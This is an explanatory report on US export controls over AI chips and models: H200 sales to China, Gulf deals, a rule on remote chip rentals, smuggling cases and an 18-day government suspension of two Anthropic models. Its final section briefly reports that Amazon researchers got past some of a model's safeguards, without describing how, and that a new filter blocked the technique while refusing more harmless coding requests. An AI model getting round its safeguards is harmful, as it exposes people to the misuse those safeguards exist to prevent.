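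- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will get remote access.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and BIS has a list of remote users from China and seven other countries.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment in the United States before export.

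BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another. Meeting all the tests removes the presumption that a licence will be denied, but does not entitle an exporter to one.

The volume limit applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, the H200 allowance will stop growing. China can therefore get many chips of a generation that Americans are moving on from, provided that Americans bought enough of them first.

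### Paying for permission

The US government collects its money through a 25% tariff that Trump announced the day before the January rule took effect. The rule itself contains no payment term. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, where the laboratory test must also take place. The chips therefore have to enter the country and incur the tariff before they can be exported to China. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on those bound for China. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* (2026) describes the charge as up to 25% of revenue.

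This detour probably has a legal purpose. The 15% arrangement of 2025 faced two serious objections. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. The government may charge exporters for services, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the cargo's value, which didn't fairly reflect the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of revenue has the same problem, since processing a licence for a billion dollars' worth of chips doesn't cost a thousand times more than processing one for a million.

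The defence that the companies volunteered is weak if the alternative was no licence, and officials had said publicly that they expected the money. The tariff is easier to defend because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A critic could still argue that the government forces the chips to enter the country only to tax them on their way out. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to bring that case, but they would be suing the office that decides their licences.

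### What reached China

Licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish those from Nvidia and AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000.

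All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Selling to them does not necessarily breach the rule's ban on military users, because the Pentagon list mainly restricts defence contracts and the export regulations define a "military end user" separately. BIS could lawfully approve a sale to Tencent, though Mast clearly thinks it should not have done so.

The chips also needed China's approval. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July, US licences covered more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. China began admitting some chips that summer under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's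 allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But US rules still set a presumption of denial for licences to supply Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Hong Kong was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export law has treated it as part of China since 2020.

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, according to people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the quarter's sales had paid for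 the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either much of the stock was unpaid for or sold in other quarters, or the estimate is too high.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing wanted companies to keep the H200s for training and run their finished models on Chinese chips where they could.

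### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford had to shut a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run short of magnets. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow H20 sales had been part of the deal over magnets.

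In October 2025 China went further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. This requirement closely resembles the US foreign direct product rule, with Chinese metals in place of American technology. China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making advanced chips.

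Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met on 30 October. China then suspended the October measures for a year but kept April's licence requirement, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump's H200 announcement followed less than six weeks later. Lutnick's account of the H20 makes it plausible that the H200 was part of the bargain, but the timing does not prove it, and Nvidia had been lobbying for the change for months.

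Farrell and Newman's theory explains how a state uses a hub against others that lack one. In this case, the United States and China each had a hub and could stop factories in the other's country. They reached a truce in which both kept their licensing systems and paid for substitutes. The Pentagon bought a stake in the main American rare-earth miner in July 2025, and China told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

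### Exporting the whole system

The administration also has a more general programme for friendly countries. Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the "American AI technology stack" told Commerce to invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal must cover a complete system: chips and data centres, data services, models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health or farming. The companies must also name their target countries and the federal help they want. Commerce chooses the winning groups with other departments. The winners can then seek government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support, but they still need any export licences the law requires.

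Commerce asked for public comments on the design in October 2025. The following February, the administration said that companies from partner countries could take part in the packages. These steps advance the programme but give little evidence about demand. The Abu Dhabi campus is not a result of the programme, since the two presidents unveiled it two months before the order. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the Gulf approvals as part of a wider policy of "compute diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. If so, the administration struck the Gulf bargain first and is now trying to bring the general programme into line with it.

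### What the bargains bought

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Lutnick had said more bluntly in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to that technology. Chip sales do create dependence, because developers write software for Nvidia's chips and find it expensive to switch. Each chip Nvidia sells also takes a sale from Huawei.

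The Gulf deals are the best evidence for this view. G42 has dropped Chinese hardware, the UAE accepts American operators, and both G42 and Humain report to BIS. But G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers under the ordinary licence requirement, well before Trump's visit. Most of the security gains seem to have come from the threat of refusal. The 2025 negotiations clearly added a larger supply of chips and a promise of investment in the United States.

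The argument applies less well to China. Chinese companies want to stay with Nvidia, as the server prices show, but their government regards that attachment as a weakness and can block imports. If it does, American permission to sell will not keep those companies on American technology.

The main argument against the bargains is that they sell exceptions to a security rule. Mast warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The approved quantities were large enough to take this seriously. If the 879,000 chips were all as powerful as an H200, they would provide more than six times the computing power of Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025. Most had still not reached the mainland by November 2026, but this was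 because Beijing refused them, so it doesn't show that the US policy is safe. The 25% payment also gives the US government a reason to approve sales that it would otherwise refuse.

Critics also say that access now depends on favour. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, had used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto business for a $2 billion deal at about the time of the UAE chip negotiations. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother, chairs both MGX and G42. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was offered in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

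Bargaining over licences is a problem whatever the motives, because poorer countries have much less to offer. Jordan has needed a licence for advanced chips since 2023, just as the UAE has, but it cannot offer to pay for enormous data centres in America. The Diffusion Rule would have given Jordan the same basic quota as its richer neighbours.

Some members of Congress want a say in these decisions. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries and ban Blackwell sales to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate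 Banking Committee*, 2026). The bill would make it harder to grant a favour to a Chinese buyer, but it would not help a buyer in Jordan find out what a licence requires.

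## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips remotely

While Washington and Beijing had yet to agree on the H200, Chinese companies could rent more powerful Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. This was generally legal until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia.

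### Why renting was legal

US export law applies when a controlled item leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands or use within a foreign country. When a company in Hangzhou rents a server in Malaysia, it sends data and instructions and gets results back, while the chip stays in the same building with the same owner. In January 2009 BIS concluded that selling computing capacity this way was outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

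Since 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. After training a model on them, it could download the weights to China and keep its copy even if it later lost the rental.

BIS had already restricted a few rentals. In May 2025 it warned that suppliers could need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen their remote users. Neither step stopped an ordinary commercial customer from renting chips in a third country.

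### Megaspeed

The best-documented company renting out chips is Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, compiles press reports about the company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had been in China, the deliveries would have needed licences even under the old rules.

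US officials also suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, which would be smuggling. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, but did not say how many were in them. Nvidia's account may be true, but a rental company earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, so it would be strange for Megaspeed to keep tens of thousands there.

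The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Huang disputes the suspicion. He resigned and returned to the job later that month.

Grunewald describes several other cases in which a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than it seemed to need. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is a drone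 distributor, and its supplier was a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### SemiAnalysis's estimates

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, thinks the total is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, as in the Abu Dhabi estimate, that would be about 750,000 recent chips. If the chips were older, there would be more of them, but their combined computing power would be lower.

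Most of the data behind this estimate is private, but part of it comes from public trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. A server that travels through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. This category includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, but the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

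Nanos and colleagues find at least about $11 billion worth of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which need about 440 megawatts. This is less than a third of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts, so most of the estimate must come from earlier years or from the firm's private data. Nanos and colleagues also believe the largest single source is chips re-exported from the United States. Some of those could be H200s that went to China legally, because BIS requires licensed H200s to pass through the United States first.

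The evidence shows that smuggling is a large business, but it isn't good enough to estimate its size to within a factor of two or three. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. The November rule targeted remote rentals, since smuggling was already a crime.

### What now needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what somebody will do with an item. It did not declare that renting a chip is an export. The supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Indirect access also counts, so renting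 through a middleman does not avoid the rule.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, centres are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could split a large cluster among neighbouring buildings and stay below the limit in each.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out the facts. A Taiwanese server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use its machines. If a firm with two employees orders 5,000 chips, the maker should probably assume that somebody else will use them. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers as well as checking the customers' names.

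The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts with local customers and later gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The control also covers chips inside foreign-made servers. US export law normally exempts foreign goods that contain only small amounts of American content, but BIS has excluded these chips from that exemption.

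Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This is a large exemption, since companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance use many chips for recommendations. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model when few people are shopping.

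BIS reviews applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so renting is easier under the rule.

Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". Cutting off a foreign company's supply is one of BIS's standard sanctions. BIS may have threatened this rather than a fine because an operator that bought its chips legally and has not changed their use has not exported or transferred anything. Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. The threat is still serious, because an operator that can't buy new chips will soon have an outdated data centre.

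BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect and less than a month before the deadline.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A Blackwell chip has about 40,000, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 Blackwell chips, or about four racks

It takes even fewer GB300s, which are newer Blackwell chips, to reach the limit. Each performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, so its highest TPP is 60,000. Three racks of GB300s would exceed the limit.

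A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny beside those of the leading developers. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Diffusion Rule, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But it could train a good model of an earlier generation. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A cluster of 758 chips would provide that many chip-hours in about five months. BIS has therefore set the limit low enough to affect much more than the largest training runs.

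TPP measures the chips' capacity, not how long anyone uses them. So on its face, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 750 for three years.

BIS is less clear about whether to combine the compute rented by several Chinese customers. It refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. An operator with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would be wise to count all 1,000 chips together.

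### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company has 4,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor. A Chinese online retailer rents 600, and a bank, a hospital group and a university rent the rest. The retailer's chips total about 9.5 million TPP, so the company does not need a licence to keep serving it.

In January 2027 the retailer asks for 200 more H100s. That would bring its total to 800 H100s and 12.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a licence before handing over the extra chips, even though they had been in Johor for two years and another tenant had been using them until the day before.

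The operator could ask the retailer whether it uses the chips for product recommendations. If it used all 800 for that, the exemption would apply. If it used them for a chatbot as well, the operator would have to work out how much capacity went to each, but cloud companies usually avoid looking closely at what their customers run.

The retailer's chips could also be split between two data centres, with 400 in each, but this would work only if the centres did not share workloads or copy data as one system. The retailer would then find it hard to train a large model across both, but could easily run copies of a finished model in each and send every question to whichever centre was free. The linking test therefore hinders training much more than inference.

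The bank could also lose out. Suppose the operator gives the retailer its 800 chips and then orders 500 more for the bank. Morrison Foerster describes the control as covering chips for use in a data centre that supplies this much compute to Chinese companies. The supplier would need an end-use licence for the bank's chips because they would go into the same building as the retailer's. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating Chinese customers from the others. A smaller operator with only one site may find it simplest to turn the retailer away.

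The retailer and the bank have little recourse. They would usually learn of a refusal from the operator, because whoever supplies or transfers the chips applies for the licence.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule applies regardless of who the customers are. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to this list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

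The evidence about Megaspeed, OBON and the trade statistics explains the choice of the Southeast Asian countries fairly well. Brazil is a less obvious choice. ByteDance's TikTok announced a very large data centre there in 2025, but that does not show that chips are being diverted.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. If Microsoft and a Malaysian rival each order 5,000 chips for neighbouring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence. Microsoft's data centre would still come under the end-use control if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

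The Diffusion Rule also made it easier for American cloud companies than for local ones to build in a middle-group country, but it at least gave local buyers a published quota. The new rule has no quota, so a country could end up with more or fewer chips than before, depending on how BIS decides the applications. Either way, the exemption makes it easier for a Malaysian ministry to rent from an American company than to build its own data centre, which is bad for Malaysia's compute sovereignty.

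BIS has also made it harder for companies in these countries to get their own chip designs manufactured. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless this is disproved in an accepted way. The rule removes some of the accepted ways for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Malaysia and Singapore. A Malaysian company that designs a chip for a purpose other than AI may therefore have more trouble getting TSMC to make it.

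### Reactions in Southeast Asia and China

Nvidia began limiting rentals to Chinese companies before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was making its cloud partners keep at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Under that requirement, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence.

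Businesses seem to have reacted more strongly than the rule required. According to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, although the rule gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are said to be trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business.

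Malaysia and Singapore had tried to show Washington that they could deal with diversion themselves. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. Singapore detained the Megaspeed executive, and its prosecutors have accused the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. These efforts did not keep either country off the list. BIS now says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system, giving both even more reason to cooperate.

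They also have to consider Chinese law. When BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who apply discriminatory foreign restrictions to them. If China takes the same view of the rental rule, the operator in Johor could be sued in China if it drops the retailer and could lose its chip supply if it doesn't. A company with no property or business in China would have little to fear from a lawsuit there, but many Southeast Asian operators have Chinese suppliers, lenders or investors.

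SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may do more training in China and more inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The linking test gives them a reason to, since inference is easier than training to spread over small, separate sites.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, and BIS officials are the contacts for questions about it. But its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. (An executive order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence.")

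Press reports suggest that the Commerce Department had been working on a remote access rule for some time. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said officials could share a plan with industry as soon as September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may well have determined when the rule came out and how strict it was, but the idea was older. Commerce may have drafted a version that the Treasury and the National Security Council then rewrote, in which case both accounts are partly right.

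It matters who chose the 12 million limit because companies can rarely challenge an export control in court, so questions from Congress and the press are among the main checks on BIS. Congress can summon the head of BIS, but he could now answer that he did not choose the limit. The National Security Council is much harder to question. Its staff advise the president and rarely testify, the Senate doesn't confirm the national security adviser, and a federal appeals court held in 1996 that the council is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The Treasury is subject to that act and has a Senate-confirmed head, but BIS does not normally consult it on licences.

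BIS will still have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system. If the officials who chose those terms work elsewhere, the person who answers an applicant may not know what those officials meant.

The Treasury's role could also affect how long the rule lasts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with China, after which the United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The rental rule could become part of a similar bargain. A Southeast Asian operator that gives up its Chinese customers now might be able to rent to them again a year later.

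### Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, which SemiAnalysis published a few days before the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States was better off when Chinese companies rented chips abroad, because American companies earned the profits and the US government could watch what Chinese developers were doing and cut them off almost instantly. They add that renting gave Chinese companies slightly less reason to buy domestic chips. They support some restrictions, but prefer something like the Diffusion Rule.

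This argument works well for chips in American-run data centres. It is weaker for a company like Megaspeed, because officials who were unsure where 50,000 of its chips were could hardly have monitored what ran on them. Cutting off a renter also does nothing about the models it has already trained. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The argument fits this kind of remote access rather well, yet the rule leaves it in place. American authorities could find and close those data centres much more easily than a warehouse in Johor.

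The controls have made Nvidia's best chips scarce in China. Downing reports that the black-market price for a rack of B300s, another Blackwell chip, had risen to $2.8 million, and that H200 servers had also become much more expensive. Buyers would not pay such prices, or go through drone distributors, if they could get enough chips in other ways. Beijing has also caused some of the scarcity by keeping out most of the licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland.

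Enforcement has been poor. If almost half of China's AI compute comes from smuggling and foreign rentals, the controls have prevented much less than the regulations suggest, and perfect enforcement could remove that share. If China's total doubles every year, this would set it back by about one year. The November rule would have a smaller effect because it covers only rentals, and BIS may license some of them.

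Chinese factories could not quickly replace the loss, since Nvidia was shipping more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei at the end of 2025. Chinese chipmakers' sales have grown under the controls, which gave buyers a strong reason to try Chinese chips. But the Chinese government was subsidising chip production long before 2022 and has since told state-funded data centres to buy domestic chips, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the American rules caused.

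The models are the hardest evidence to interpret. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and many American startups rely on Chinese models, as Patel and colleagues note. The controls may have failed because Chinese developers got the chips anyway. Compute may also matter less than supporters of the controls assume, because developers can make training more efficient or learn from the outputs of stronger models. It is also possible that the controls have worked and that China would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model gives some support to this last explanation, since it attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute than the leading closed models had.

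All three explanations could be partly true, and the size of the gap isn't enough to distinguish them. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips since 2022, or with no access at all. The months after 17 February 2027 should be more informative, because many Chinese developers could lose their rented chips at about the same time. If their next models are late or unusually small, that would be some of the best evidence so far that chip controls slow Chinese AI. The evidence would be weaker if Beijing used those same months to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

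## The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, five months before the rule on rented chips, the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later in return for several commitments.

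### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government did not object.

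On Thursday evening Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, warned officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

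*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead counts the 90 minutes from the letter. The Axios version fits the timing better because Fable stayed online for more than four hours after the letter came.

Lutnick required a licence for "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. US export law defines a foreign person roughly as any foreign company or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a bank in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Anthropic was already keeping out foreign adversaries, so most of the people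 who lost access came from friendly countries.

A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Business accounts make the problem harder. If Anthropic had kept Fable running only for Americans, a US software company with three programmers on work visas would have had to block those three and any internal tool that passed their requests to Fable in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers about this kind of indirect use.

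Users could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, and those of its competitors. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more damage.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let the company reopen Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Fable stayed offline. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited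 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. His letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The specific terms of these commitments are undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal if he did.

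Anthropic published a more detailed list. The company said it would give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, share information about misuse faster, and set aside a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with federal agencies, so not all of it resulted from the order. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless coding requests.

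### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a specific company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately and are normally confidential. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes BIS's growing use of them, including for Nvidia's sales to China.

These letters usually concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national. It also went through less review than an ordinary licence application. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

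Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but says nobody had used the regulation before to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person.

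A ban limited to China would not work, as the government could point out, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Denmark. But the same officer could also borrow an American's account, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). If he had, the best defence would be that interim controls exist for emergencies, which is reasonable for a requirement that lasts a few weeks but much weaker for one with no end date.

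### Whether sending a prompt is an export

When an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and it is doubtful that answering a question releases the model that produced the answer.

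In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling. Controls on each would affect very different groups of people.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic, for foreign staff who handle them | Does not reach customers |
| Dangerous answers | Anthropic, for foreign users who could get them | Commerce must show which controlled items the answers help people make or use |
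| Any use of the running model | Anthropic, for every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

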